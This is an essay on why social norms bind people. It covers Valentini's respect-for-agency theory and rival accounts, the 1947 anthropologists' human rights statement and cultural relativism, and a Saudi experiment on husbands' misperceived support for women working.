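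A commitment is genuine if the person would keep it after reflection and without the threat of punishment. Some women in South Asia support norms that put the nutrition of their husbands and sons before their own. Several commentators believe that oppression produced this support, and if so, the support creates no duty. In her book, Valentini calls genuine commitments "authentic", a use unrelated to Donaldson and Dunfee's count of approval and compliance.

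The condition of permissibility excludes sincere but immoral commitments. A bakery owner, for example, has no duty to let a racist apprentice refuse to serve customers from ethnic minorities. Because Valentini does not equate morality with local custom, she can say that the rules of a slave society bind nobody. But she leaves readers to supply their own theory of what is permissible. Her third condition is that respecting the commitment must not be too burdensome.

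The duty is stronger when the commitment is more central to people's lives. Valentini considers it worse to swear in a sacred place than to jump a bus queue, because people's religion usually matters more to them than queuing does.

### Four rival explanations

Many philosophers would first try to explain the authority of norms by the benefits of having them. The simple version of this view fails in the case of the empty road, where stopping benefits nobody. A better version uses a distinction that *Must I Honor Your Convictions?* (Nieswandt 2024) draws between reasons for having a practice and reasons for acting within it. Football has an offside rule because it makes the game livelier, but a player cannot defend an offside goal by saying it livened up a dull match. The benefits of private property might likewise justify the practice as a whole, and its rules would then apply even to a harmless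 use of someone else's barbecue.

Valentini replies that the offside rule binds players because they have agreed to play football, whereas traffic rules bind drivers because they reduce danger. Nieswandt objects that this explains each example separately, while her own account gives the same explanation for games, law, grammar and morality. Nieswandt seems right that Valentini has not refuted her. But a visitor might accept that a practice is worthwhile for the people who have it and still ask why he must follow its rules.

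David Owens, in *Bound by Convention* (2022), argues that having an obligation can itself be good for us. Testini (2025), in *When in Rome…*, compares Owens's book with Valentini's and quotes Owens's remark that his daughter usually needs him to be obliged to help her. Valentini objects that we do not have a duty just because having it would be good for us. Owens replies that the value of an obligation makes sense of people's decision to fulfil it. Testini finds this reply inadequate because a reason can justify an action without requiring it. A stranger's need, for example, may justify a large sacrifice that nobody is obliged to make.

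The fairness account starts from the idea that free riding is wrong. If others make an effort to produce something that a person enjoys, she should do her share, even if nobody would notice the difference. This explains why citizens should pay taxes and why doctoral students should attend a workshop that depends on attendance. Valentini objects that it does not explain why a driver should stop at a red light on an empty road. If every driver went through red lights on empty roads, the roads would be just as safe, so a driver who does this is not exploiting anyone's restraint.

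Reliance can explain some very demanding duties. In a country where children are expected to look after their ageing parents, parents may have made no other plans, and a child who refuses could leave them destitute. Valentini's counterexample is a waiter who knows that a customer never tips. The customer disappoints no expectation by not tipping, yet the norm of tipping still applies to him. A defender could say that the waiter is entitled to expect a tip even if he does not predict one. But that entitlement would come from the norm, and the norm's authority is what needs explaining.

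Margaret Gilbert argues that members of a group are bound because they have committed themselves together. A joint commitment arises when people express their readiness to commit with the others and this is common knowledge among them. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) defends the idea by appealing to a kind of right that she finds in many central social phenomena. If a norm rests on a joint commitment, each party has a right to the others' conformity. This is an attractive explanation of why people feel entitled to rebuke someone who breaks a norm, and not merely to dislike what he did.

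Valentini doubts that strangers at a bus stop have committed themselves to anything together. She also finds it odd to say that a queue-jumper violates the rights of everyone in the country who supports queuing. On her own account, the content of the norm determines whom a queue-jumper wrongs. If she jumped a queue in an English village, she would owe an apology to the people in the queue but not to passers-by.

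Valentini acknowledges that she and Gilbert are partly answering different questions. The obligations Gilbert describes are not moral, and even members of a Mafia-style organisation have them to one another, though morality outweighs them. Someone could therefore accept both Gilbert's explanation of what members owe one another and Valentini's explanation of what morality requires of everybody.

### A member, a dissenter and a visitor

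In the town described earlier, 800 of the 1,000 residents accept a norm that shops stay shut on the weekly day of rest. Suppose a baker accepts the norm, a shopkeeper who has lived there all her life has always rejected it, and a trader from elsewhere wants to set up a stall on one day of rest. The accounts differ about which of them has a reason to stay closed, and about why it matters that 800 residents accept the norm.

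| Account | Baker (accepts) | Shopkeeper (rejects) | Trader (visits) | How numbers matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, simple version | Yes, if opening would spoil the day of rest | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition, but one stall may do little harm | Enough shops must close to produce the benefit |
| Fairness | Yes, because she enjoys a day off that depends on others closing | Yes, if she profits from others closing | Yes, if he comes because the shops are shut | Enough shops must close to produce the benefit |
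| Reliance | Yes, if others have planned around her closing | No, if everyone knows that she means to open | Usually not | One person who relies on the norm may be enough |
| Joint commitment | Yes | No, unless she has expressed readiness to commit | No | Only those who join are bound, however many they are |
| Respect for agency | Yes | Yes, unless the cost is too high | Yes, unless the cost is too high | Enough people must be committed for the norm to exist |

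The shopkeeper is the hardest of the three. She may not want a day off, but if she opens and serves her closed rivals' customers, she profits from their restraint, which the fairness account condemns. Gilbert's account is harder to apply if she has closed on that day for twenty years to avoid trouble, because her neighbours could reasonably think she had joined them, although she never meant to.

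For Valentini, the shopkeeper has the duty even though she rejects the norm, because the duty comes from other people's commitments. The baker's duty comes from the same source. Her own commitment may give her further reasons to close, but Valentini doubts that it gives her a further moral obligation. The baker, the shopkeeper and the trader therefore start with the same duty. This seems reasonable for the trader, who goes home the next day, but the burden is much greater for the shopkeeper, who may have to live with the norm for the rest of her life.

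On the simple benefit account, a large majority can weaken the reason to comply. If 99 shops out of 100 close, the last one hardly disturbs the peace by opening, but if so many open that the day of rest barely survives, a few more might ruin it. For Valentini, the number of people who accept a norm determines whether it exists, though she doesn't specify how many are enough. On her view, a rise in acceptance from 80% to 95% would not by itself strengthen the duty. People might have a stronger duty to follow a norm that 60% regard as part of who they are than one that 95% support mildly.

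It is less clear why Valentini needs a threshold at all. If each person's commitments deserve respect, they should deserve it before enough people share them to make a norm. In the district where only 60 of the 220 residents support closing, those 60 are as committed as supporters elsewhere in the town. Nieswandt illustrates the problem with an imaginary neighbour who parades down the street every morning wearing only the national flag. He wants passers-by to stand to attention for a moment, and he has put leaflets in every letterbox to tell them so. His wish is sincere, permissible and easy to satisfy, but Nieswandt thinks that nobody has even a weak duty to grant it. Like Valentini, she thinks a shared convention would make a difference, but she finds nothing in Valentini's theory to explain why.

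Valentini's article suggests a partial answer. Outside private life, people cannot learn every stranger's commitments, and it would be undesirable to try. Local norms are easier to discover and usually reflect what people nearby care about, so following them is a sensible default. On this reading, majority acceptance is mainly evidence about whom one would be disrespecting. That explains why a visitor should begin with local norms, but it does not resolve the neighbour's case, because he has already told everyone what he wants in his leaflets.

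### Is following a norm the same as respecting its supporters?

An anonymous reviewer of Valentini's article objected that respecting a Catholic friend means not obstructing her religion, and perhaps making room for it, but hardly means going to Mass. Valentini answers that Catholic norms usually apply only to Catholics, and that a norm requiring everyone to practise Catholicism would bind nobody because it would violate freedom of conscience. With other norms, she argues, there is no real difference between leaving the practice alone and taking part. For example, a guest who stays seated during grace at an Oxford college dinner disrupts the custom of standing just by not taking part.

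This answer works well for queues and dinners but less well for the day of rest. If the shopkeeper opens, the other 800 can still close their shops or stay at home, so she frustrates only their commitment about how she should behave. The church-goer who needs a later meeting, by contrast, is asking to be able to live her own life.

Testini's criticism of Valentini bears on this difference. He argues that people normally intend only their own actions, so they cannot strictly intend a norm to govern everyone. In his view, supporters desire the norm to be a general standard and commit themselves to doing their part. Testini considers this change fairly minor, but it may matter more than he allows. Valentini bases the duty of respect on commitments, which people make their own, and not on desires that simply arise in them. If supporters only desire that other people follow the norm, she needs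 a further argument for why a dissenter must satisfy that desire.

Nieswandt doubts more generally that respect for convictions explains why people follow one another's customs. She suggests that kindness or concern for others' happiness would explain it just as well in trivial cases, and that in important conflicts the supposed duty seems to disappear. Adams (2024), in *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, questions the search for one principle behind queues, football rules and laws. He thinks this search reflects what the philosopher Bernard Williams called the "morality system", and that most social norms can be considered on their own terms.

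In a response to five critics, including Nieswandt and Adams, Valentini discusses whether her principle is plausible and whether the force of norms is primarily moral. Her cases give some support to a single principle, because kindness cannot explain what is wrong with using a barbecue whose owner will never find out. But a principle that covers a few puzzling cases may still be a minor part of why most norms matter.

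### When the majority's commitment burdens a minority

Valentini's principle of respect for people's commitments applies to dissenters as much as to the majority. She begins with a low-stakes case. A Japanese tourist has eaten well at a German restaurant, where customers normally tip. Japan has a strong norm against tipping, and the thought of doing it makes him uncomfortable. Respect for the Germans' commitments gives him a reason to tip, but respect for his commitments also gives the restaurant a reason not to expect a tip.

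Valentini thinks that he should tip, even if his norm means more to him than theirs does to them, for the practical reason that people in public places need rules they can all find out. She adds that asking him to tip still does him a very small wrong. The wrong to refugees can be much larger. She accepts that a country may normally ask them to follow its norms, within moral limits, but thinks that when they make considerable sacrifices to do so, others should recognise the wrong and take reasonable steps to reduce it.

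This is an important difference from a simple count, in which the outvoted side has no remaining claim. Suppose the shopkeeper belongs to a minority faith with a different day of rest. If she closed on both days of rest, she could trade only five days a week, while the baker could trade six. Her religion is central to her life, while many of the 800 may just enjoy the quiet. Everyone in town knows her reasons, so the practical argument for a uniform rule is weaker than it was in the restaurant. An exemption for her would probably burden the others little, and Valentini's principle seems to favour it.

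But Valentini's theory can support that result in several ways, and it can also support other results. If the norm makes people observe a religion they do not share, it may be impermissible, and then the shopkeeper never had a duty to close. If the norm is permissible, losing a sixth of her trading days may still be too high a cost for her to have that duty. If the cost is acceptable, she has a duty to close, though her own religious commitment may outweigh it. A defender of the norm could reply that it only protects a common day off, that five days' trade is enough to live on, and that the majority is deeply attached to the day.

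Nieswandt argues that this flexibility makes the theory nearly empty. Her example is a pacifist who is asked to stand for the national anthem. Standing takes almost no effort, but to him it may mean endorsing militarism. Readers of Valentini could conclude that standing is too great a burden for him, that patriotism, like Catholicism, may not be imposed on unbelievers, or that he should simply stand. Valentini does say that nobody has to sacrifice her own projects altogether, for example by spending half her time helping a friend build a house. Nieswandt thinks that this limit settles very few real disputes.

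In her book, Valentini calls the theory's openness "a feature, not a bug". People with different moral views can agree that respect for agency gives norms their force, even if they disagree about which norms have that force. This is a fair defence of a theory about where norms get their authority, but it helps the shopkeeper less, because the theory leaves open the points on which she and her neighbours disagree.

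She might also worry about who judges whether a commitment is genuine. Valentini's test rightly discounts approval given out of fear, but it would also let an outsider dismiss sincere supporters as victims of indoctrination. To apply the test properly, the outsider would have to know what people would think after reflection and without the threat of punishment, which he cannot learn by counting who accepts the norm today.

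## The anthropologists' 1947 statement and the problem of dissenters

In the first half of the twentieth century, several leading American anthropologists came close to equating morality with local custom, which Valentini does not do. Franz Boas and his students, who included Ruth Benedict, Margaret Mead and Melville Herskovits, rejected the usual assumption that Western values were superior. They developed cultural relativism, the view that people should understand a culture's values in the context of that culture and not judge them by another culture's standards. It began as a rule for doing research without prejudice, but in 1947 Herskovits used it to advise the United Nations on human rights.

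### Herskovits's advice to the United Nations

The UN's Commission on Human Rights, under Eleanor Roosevelt, was then preparing what became the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, ran a worldwide survey to support this work, and Herskovits replied. Goodale's *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary* quotes a letter in which Herskovits told the president of the American Anthropological Association that he had revised his reply so that the Association could forward it to the Commission. The Association's executive board, which included Herskovits, revised the text and submitted it. *American Anthropologist* published it in December 1947 as the "Statement on Human Rights".

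The board argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so anyone who respects individuals must also respect cultural differences. It said that scientists have found no method for ranking cultures. It also held that standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so the more a declaration relies on one culture's moral code, the less it applies to humanity as a whole. The board concluded that worldwide standards should start from the idea that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom".

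*Anthropologists and moral relativism*, a Pomona College course handout, identifies three arguments in the statement, which have different consequences for a dissenter. The first is that some values, such as individual freedom, are universal and are best realised by leaving cultures alone. Someone who accepts this has a reason to object when a culture suppresses a member's freedom. The second argument is political: Europeans had behaved so badly abroad that they should face as many barriers as possible. This implies nothing about whether a dissenter is right. The third, relativist argument is that each society should define its own members' rights, which means a dissenter has only the rights her society gives her.

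Englund (2016), in *Human rights*, thinks that later critics exaggerated the statement's relativism and missed Herskovits's point about history, which was that colonised peoples had reason to distrust declarations of freedom from countries that had exploited them. Herskovits also complained that people had overlooked the similarities between cultures, a complaint that Englund thinks a relativist would hardly have made. This is a fair defence of much of the statement, but the sentence about living "as his society defines freedom" is difficult to read as a point about history. Englund also calls the statement prescient because political and military elites in Asia and Africa later refused to accept the Universal Declaration. However, those elites' right to speak for their peoples is disputed, as it is whenever governments appeal to cultural difference in diplomacy.

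The Association had a similar problem, because it published the statement without a vote of its members. The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* explains that Herskovits wrote in a personal capacity, although people later took his text for something like an official position. The members were therefore like a community whose values one person had described on their behalf.

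Some supporters of universal rights also relied on thin evidence, later citing UNESCO's survey as proof that the principles of human rights were present in all the world's cultures. Goodale, who found 22 responses in the archives beyond the 30 that UNESCO published, considers this claim implausible. Even if all 52 respondents had agreed, they could hardly have established what most people in every culture believed.

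### "Underlying cultural values" and Nazi Germany

Two years after the war, readers would naturally ask whether respect for cultures extended to Nazi Germany. The board wrote that appeals to "underlying cultural values" could make citizens realise that their government was denying them participation or trying to conquer weaker peoples, and so restrain discrimination and conquest.

This answer assumes that a culture's real values can differ from what its state does. That is plausible, but the difference can take more than one form. Suppose a government takes the vote away from a minority:

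- Most citizens may disapprove but be unable to stop it. The government then misrepresents their values, and a free and honest survey would reveal this.
- Most citizens may approve, but also hold a more basic value, such as fairness, that the policy violates. A survey about the policy would find support for it, and critics would have to persuade people that their own values conflict.
- Most citizens may approve, and nothing else they value may count against the policy. In that case there is no underlying value to appeal to.

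The anthropologist Julian Steward replied to the statement in 1948. He suspected that the passage "may have been a loophole to exclude Germany from the advocated tolerance". He thought anthropologists had to either tolerate everything or fight intolerance and conquest in all their forms. He also asked whether respecting each society's own idea of freedom meant approving of caste in India and racial caste in the United States.

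Steward's choice is too stark, since someone can tolerate many practices and oppose a few if she has a principle for telling them apart. But the board had left itself no such principle. Germans in the 1930s had inherited many values, including obedience, national pride and Christian charity. To claim that the values opposed to the regime were the underlying ones, the board needed either evidence that they were more basic to Germans or a moral reason for preferring them. It gave no such evidence, and it had just denied that anyone could rank values scientifically.

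Homer Barnett, who also replied in 1948, objected to presenting such views as science. He and Steward concluded that anthropologists should stick to science in their professional role and debate values only as individuals. This would have avoided the contradiction, but it offered a persecuted minority little help. Anthropologists who followed this advice could still usefully report that the minority existed and what it thought.

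### The Association changes its position

According to Englund, anthropologists then largely neglected human rights until the 1980s, when many began to combine research with activism. In June 1999 a majority of the American Anthropological Association's members voted for a very different text, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999). It takes the Universal Declaration as a "base line" and gives people and groups a right to realise their "capacity for culture", provided they do not diminish the same capacity in others. If a society denies this opportunity to any of its members, the Association has a responsibility to "protest and oppose".

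Dissenters gained a good deal from this change. The right includes changing the conditions of one's social life as well as reproducing them, so a woman who wants to alter a custom is exercising her capacity for culture as much as the elders who defend it. But groups have the right too, so the elders could claim that the custom is how their community realises its capacity, and she could answer that it diminishes hers. The proviso seems to favour her, though the two sides would probably disagree about what counts as diminishing someone's capacity.

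The American Anthropological Association's human rights committee discussed a further declaration in 2013, according to the concept note for the *Third AAA Declaration on Human Rights* (2015). The Association's 2020 statement reaffirmed its 1999 commitment and added that laws protect human rights but do not create them, so a government cannot abolish a right by repealing a law. But the Association also wrote that no jurisdiction should impose its interpretation of these rights on another, and that "all interested parties and their decision-making representatives" must ratify the relevant laws. A dissenter is an interested party, but the representatives may be the people she disagrees with.

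### If right means approved by one's society

The board conflated two claims that philosophers now distinguish. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines metaethical relativism as the view that no single morality is uniquely true or better justified than all the others. Normative relativism is the view that people should not judge or interfere with others whose morality differs from their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains why the metaethical claim does not establish the normative one. If moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in one society and false in another. A relativist therefore can't assume that a state violates its own morality when it conquers another.

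Benedict stated a simple form of metaethical relativism in her 1934 essay "Anthropology and the Abnormal", where she called morality "a convenient term for socially approved habits". The essay is largely about people who do not fit their own culture. On the Melanesian island of Dobu, where people lived in constant fear of sorcery and poisoning, one man was cheerful, liked work and enjoyed helping others. His neighbours laughed at him and thought him crazy. Benedict argued that another society would have considered him normal. But if morality is only what a society approves, it is hard to see how his kindness could have been morally good on Dobu.

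The same definition causes trouble for anyone who tries to reform her society:

1. A practice is wrong in a society if and only if most members disapprove of it.
2. When a reformer begins to campaign against a practice, most members do not disapprove of it.
3. The practice is therefore not wrong at that time, and she is mistaken when she says it is.
4. If she persuades a majority, the practice becomes wrong and her claim becomes true.

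In a society of 1,000 people, the practice becomes wrong when the 501st person turns against it. The first 500 all adopted a false belief, however good their reasons were, and the reformer was mistaken the whole time she was persuading them. Her arguments made her claim true only by changing people's minds, so a successful campaign of lies would have done the same.

Most people probably do not think about their neighbours' moral disagreements in this way. A 2011 study by Sarkissian and colleagues, cited in the encyclopedia, found that people were more likely to think only one side of a moral disagreement could be right when both sides came from the same culture. On Benedict's definition, a survey would settle such a disagreement. The finding is less of a problem for relativists who think that a culture has basic standards that most of its members could be mistaken about.

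The philosopher James Rachels gave a well-known version of the objection in *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986). If cultural relativism were true, he argued, people could not call another society's customs morally inferior to their own. They could also decide what is right just by consulting their own society's code. In Rachels's example, a South African who wondered whether apartheid was right would only need to check whether it conformed to that code. People would also have to give up the ordinary idea of moral progress, because there would be no outside standard by which a society's new code could be better than its old one.

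Rachels's South African example also raises the question of who counts as a member of the society. Black South Africans were most of the population and overwhelmingly rejected apartheid, so apartheid would fail a majority test across the whole country. It could pass only if the society were defined as the white minority, and apartheid itself had excluded everyone else from political membership.

Rachels granted that relativists can accept one kind of reformer, someone like Martin Luther King who criticises a society for failing to live up to its own ideals. Under relativism, though, nobody can criticise the ideals themselves. The encyclopedia describes a similar reply about slavery in the United States. Some Americans argued against slavery before the Civil War, and the country arguably made progress by accepting what its existing values implied. On this view, a society's moral truths are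 whatever its fundamental standards imply, even if most people may not have noticed those implications.

This theory is much better than Benedict's definition, and it explains what Herskovits's board may have meant by underlying values. It allows that an abolitionist could have been right while nearly everyone around her was wrong. But majority acceptance is then no longer the test of particular judgements, and the theory doesn't explain how to identify the fundamental standards. Defenders of slavery also appealed to standards that many Americans held, including property and the authority of scripture. The theory still implies that a reformer is mistaken if her society has no ideal that supports her.

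Overlapping groups create another difficulty. The shopkeeper described earlier lives in a town where 80% accept the norm of closing on the day of rest, and in a district where 73% reject it. If most of those who reject it think shops are free to open, then opening is wrong by the town's standards and permissible by the district's. Relativists can avoid a contradiction by saying that each verdict is true relative to its own group, but that does not help the shopkeeper decide whether to open. Someone whose religious group and nation accept different norms about abortion faces the same problem with more at stake.

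A relativist could try to say which group has authority over which question, but that is itself a moral choice. She could also make moral truth relative to each individual, so that group boundaries don't matter. The shopkeeper would then not be bound by her neighbours' opinions, but the theory would lose the idea that morality is something people share, which many relativists find attractive.

### What relativists can offer a dissenter

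Gilbert Harman made moral obligation depend on agreements among particular people rather than on the approval of a whole society. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), he argued that saying a person ought to do something implies that she has motivating reasons to do it. He thought people usually have such reasons because they have implicitly agreed with others to act in certain ways. On this account, an agreement among 800 neighbours about the day of rest binds the shopkeeper only if she has joined it, as with Margaret Gilbert's joint commitments.

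The same argument limits what the dissenter can say to her neighbours. If they share no agreement with her that supports her complaint, she cannot truthfully tell them that they ought, in Harman's sense, to stop. She can still condemn what they do, as Harman allowed people to call Hitler evil, but she cannot claim that they have a reason to change. His theory therefore suits a dissenter who wants to be left alone better than one who wants to reform her neighbours.

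Unequal power is a further problem. Harman suggested that people regard the duty not to harm others as stronger than the duty to help them because rich and poor would both agree not to harm, while the rich would resist an extensive duty to help. This may explain how some moral rules arose, but it also suggests that the rules will favour people who can more easily refuse to agree. As the encyclopedia notes, it may be prudent for the weak to accept a bargain that has no genuine authority over them. A woman who accepts her family's rules because she has nowhere else to live is in much the same position.

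David Wong's view gives dissenters more support. He thinks that several moralities can be true, but that human nature and the purposes of morality limit which ones. On his view, a morality has to promote social cooperation and individual flourishing, help people develop an identity and act effectively, and include some norm of reciprocity, or returning good for good. A society's acceptance does not by itself give a morality authority, so even a lone dissenter can be right that her society's morality is inadequate.

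Her chances depend on what she objects to. A norm that kept women illiterate would obviously damage their flourishing and ability to act, so she could criticise it without relying on foreign values. But Wong intends the limits to allow very different moralities, including some that emphasise family and community over individual rights. A norm about closing shops would easily fall within them. A norm that reserved senior posts for men would be harder to judge, because its defenders might claim that it serves cooperation and gives everyone a respected role.

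For a dissenter such as the shopkeeper, the most useful part of Wong's theory is the limits it places on every morality. In his later book *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that serious disagreement is inevitable, so an adequate morality must include a value he calls accommodation. People should seek peaceful and non-coercive relations with those they disagree with, learn from them and be willing to compromise. The shopkeeper's neighbours might therefore owe her a serious discussion of an exemption even if their norm is acceptable. According to the encyclopedia, this argument does not strictly follow from Wong's relativism, because it depends on those universal limits.

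J. David Velleman, in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, asks how customs could give people real reasons if no reason is independent of every community's perspective. He answers that social life is impossible unless people can interpret what others are doing, and that communities construct different types of action. In a town with a day of rest, for example, closing a shop can count as keeping the day, while elsewhere it may mean only that the owner is away. Each person therefore has a reason to act in ways her neighbours can recognise, so local customs can have force for those who live among them without being valid everywhere.

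This gives a dissenter a reason to conform, but being understood is different from being approved of. If the shopkeeper opens and explains that her own faith has a different day of rest, her neighbours may understand her and still object. A dissenter is worse off if her community has no name for her complaint. Before American feminists began to use the term "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, women struggled to make others see the pattern of behaviour it describes as a wrong. Velleman's account helps explain why such reformers have to invent concepts as well as win arguments. But if all reasons depend on a community's perspective, it is unclear how a reformer can be right before her community can understand her.

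### Cultures without a single voice

Michele Moody-Adams rejects relativism and questions the view of culture behind the dispute. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she argues that cultures contain internal disagreement, and that researchers cannot take one member's account as the culture's own view. The philosopher John Ladd, for example, based his 1957 study of Navajo ethics largely on conversations with one informant. A careful interviewer could learn a lot this way about how one thoughtful Navajo reasoned, but not how many others would have agreed with him or what the women around him would have said.

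The South African-born anthropologist Max Gluckman had a political reason to distrust the idea of separate cultures. Englund quotes his remark that a scholar could emphasise "obstinate differences" in the seclusion of a Cambridge college, but liberal South Africans could not, because their government used such differences to segregate people and treat them as inferior. The danger of such misuse is greatest when officials decide both where a culture ends and what its members believe.

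Moody-Adams also argues that moral reform often comes from a deeper understanding of concepts people already have, such as justice, rather than from inventing entirely new ones. If a woman says that her community's idea of respect requires letting women speak at meetings, and the elders disagree, both are interpreting that idea. The elders' interpretation may be more popular, but that does not make hers foreign or mistaken.

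Relativists can accept much of this. A defender of fundamental standards already expects members to argue about what those standards imply, and Wong can accept that people in one society weigh the same values differently. Benedict's definition is harder to defend, because it requires a society to have an answer even when its members are divided. If they split 52% to 48%, the definition makes the majority's view the moral truth.

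But internal disagreement does not prove the dissenter right. Members of a culture can reinterpret its ideals in cruel ways as well as generous ones, and some norms do have the support of 95% of the people who live under them. An outsider should not dismiss such agreement just because somebody objects. Moody-Adams gives the dissenter standing to be heard as a member of the culture, but the dissenter still needs a moral argument to show that the other 95% are mistaken. Of the three relativists, Wong leaves the dissenter the most room to make one.

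## Saudi men's hidden support for women working

In arguments about relativism, the dissenter is usually someone who disagrees with most of her society. But people can also wrongly think they are dissenters when most of their neighbours privately agree with them. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found something close to this among married men in Saudi Arabia, and tested experimentally what the men would do once they learned what others thought.

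### What husbands in Riyadh thought, and what they guessed

Fewer than 15% of Saudi women aged 15 and over had jobs in 2017. Under the custom of male guardianship, a husband usually made the final decision on whether his wife worked. The law had required a guardian's permission until 2011, and many employers still asked for it.

In October 2017 the researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35, all with at least some college education, to a Riyadh hotel in 17 sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. They answered anonymously on their own phones, and the researchers turned every other chair round so that nobody could read a neighbour's screen.

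One of several statements about the labour market was "In my opinion, women should be allowed to work outside of the home." Each man said whether he agreed and then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed. The man with the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

Overall, 87% of the men agreed, but their average guess was 63%. Most of the men (72%) underestimated the level of agreement in their own session, and the average gap was 24 percentage points. Men who knew more people in the room tended to guess more accurately.

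These men were young, educated and urban, so the researchers also looked at broader samples. In their early 2018 online survey of about 1,500 married men aged 18 to 35 across the country, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated the level of agreement. Support was neither new nor confined to the young. In the Arab Barometer, a separate survey from 2010–2011, 77% of about 700 Saudi men agreed that a married woman could work outside the home if she wished, including 74% of those over 35. The researchers did not survey women themselves, but 92% of Saudi women in the Arab Barometer agreed.

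### What changed when men learned the figures

Next, a random half of the men in the hotel saw charts of how many people in their session had agreed, while the other half saw no charts. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for an online service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men again and got usable answers from 381 of them.

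| Outcome | Not informed | Informed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% | 0.033 |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% | 0.001 |
| Wife had interviewed for a job outside the home | 1.1% | 5.8% | 0.011 |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% | 0.471 |
| Husband would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% | 0.016 |
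| Husband's average guess of support among neighbours | 43.9% | 56.6% | Below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the information had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so the rise in employment was not significant. (The charts in the paper show p-values half as large, as one-sided tests would, but employment fails on those too.)

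The result for interviews is also fragile. The percentages represent two wives in one group and 11 in the other, and the p-value rises to 0.050 after correcting for testing several outcomes. The later outcomes also depend on what husbands told an interviewer, and a man who had learned that others approved might have been more willing to mention his wife's job search. The sign-up decision is stronger evidence because it cost the husband $5 and required him to give his wife's contact details.

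If mistaken beliefs were keeping men from signing up, the information should have affected mainly those who had guessed too low. Sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5% among men whose guesses were not too high. Among men who had guessed too high, the change from 30.9% to 28.2% was not significant. This is the expected pattern, but the difference between the two effects was not significant either (p = 0.115). Sign-ups also rose by about 11 points among the 65 men who had opposed women working, but this increase was not significant.

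In a second experiment, in early 2020, a Saudi survey company offered 291 women a one-day job. They could phone people from home for 200 riyals, or interview them in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus travel costs. The company told all the women that it supported Vision 2030, a government plan that encourages women to work. It also told a random half about the 82% figure from the national survey. Of the women told the figure, 33.3% chose the mall and 26.5% turned up to work there, compared with 18.1% and 15.3% of the other women. Both differences were statistically significant, though a single day's work may be easier to explain to relatives than a career.

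### Which norm did these men have?

Pluralistic ignorance, strictly defined, means that people mistake the majority's opinion for a minority's. In 1968, for example, most white Americans substantially overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. The men in the hotel did not quite fit this definition, because their average guess of 63% was still a majority. Months later, the men who had seen no charts guessed that only 44% of their neighbours would agree, which does fit. But the practical problem can arise even when people know which view is the majority's. A husband who thinks that a third of his neighbours would look down on him may decide that this is too many.

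Evidence from the same men could have led an outsider to different conclusions about whether Riyadh had a norm against wives working outside the home.

| What the outsider counts | Result | Is there a norm against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wives who worked outside the home at the time | 8% | Apparently yes |
| Men who thought women should be allowed to | 87% | No |
| Support that men expected in the room | 63% on average | Perhaps a weak one |
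| Support that uninformed men later expected among neighbours | 44% on average | Probably yes |

Donaldson and Dunfee's test for an authentic norm requires both approval and compliance. A rule that wives should stay at home almost certainly failed this test, because so few men could have approved of it. The opposite rule, that a husband ought to let his wife work, is harder to judge. Most men seem to have approved of it, but we don't know how many complied, because nobody recorded how many wives had asked to take a job and been refused.

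The private figure also has limits, since a man can think that women should be allowed to work and still prefer that his own wife stay at home. Even among the informed men, 68% took the gift card. Some may have had practical reasons, since about 65% of all the wives already had a job, mostly one they did from home. The experiment therefore shows that mistaken beliefs about other men kept some wives from looking for work, but it does not show that those beliefs explain most of the low rate of employment.

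### Bicchieri's definition

Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms was written with such gaps between private and public attitudes in mind. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, calls a rule a social norm in a population if a large enough part of the population meets two conditions. Each of these people:

- knows that the rule exists and applies to the situation; and
- prefers to follow it if she believes that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect her to follow it and may punish her if she does not.

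Some people don't need the threat of punishment to follow a social norm, because they regard others' expectations as legitimate. Bicchieri uses the term "social norm" only for situations in which people's interests partly conflict, so that a person may be tempted to break the rule.

Bicchieri gives an example of an unpopular norm in a community where most women dislike wearing a veil, but each believes that the others think she has a religious duty to wear one. When a woman wears a veil, the others take it as evidence that women are devout. They may all secretly feel like deviants without questioning the norm.

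Bicchieri also distinguishes whether a norm exists from whether people follow it. Suppose that 70 of 100 husbands would keep their wives at home if they thought that most other men did so and expected it of them, and 60 of the 70 do think so. The norm exists because the 70 would follow it under those conditions, and 60 do follow it. If a survey then convinces 50 of the 60 that other men do not expect it, only 10 still follow the norm. It still exists, because all 70 would follow it if they had those expectations. A test of private approval might have found only 13 supporters, and therefore no norm, both before and after the survey.

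The Saudi results partly fit her account. The information changed some men's beliefs about what others approved of, and about one man in twelve seems to have signed his wife up because of it, as one would expect if those men had been conforming on condition that others approved. But the charts didn't show what other husbands did, and the men could still see that few wives in the neighbourhood went out to work. Some of the men who took the gift card may have been waiting for others to go first.

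Her definition is a better guide than private approval to what people will do in the short term. An employer who relied only on the 87% figure might have advertised jobs outside the home and been puzzled by the lack of applicants. But the employer would be wrong to conclude that the community valued keeping women at home, and to stop advertising out of respect. Valentini holds that a norm requires people to believe in it, so she would say there was little for the employer to respect.

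### Why people misstate their views

Someone who hides her opinion also makes it harder for others to know what people think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when social pressure leads people to state a preference in public that differs from their private one. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he treats this as a trade-off between the satisfaction of being honest and the risk of losing one's reputation, job or freedom. Each person who gives in adds to the apparent support for the official view, which makes honesty riskier for the next person.

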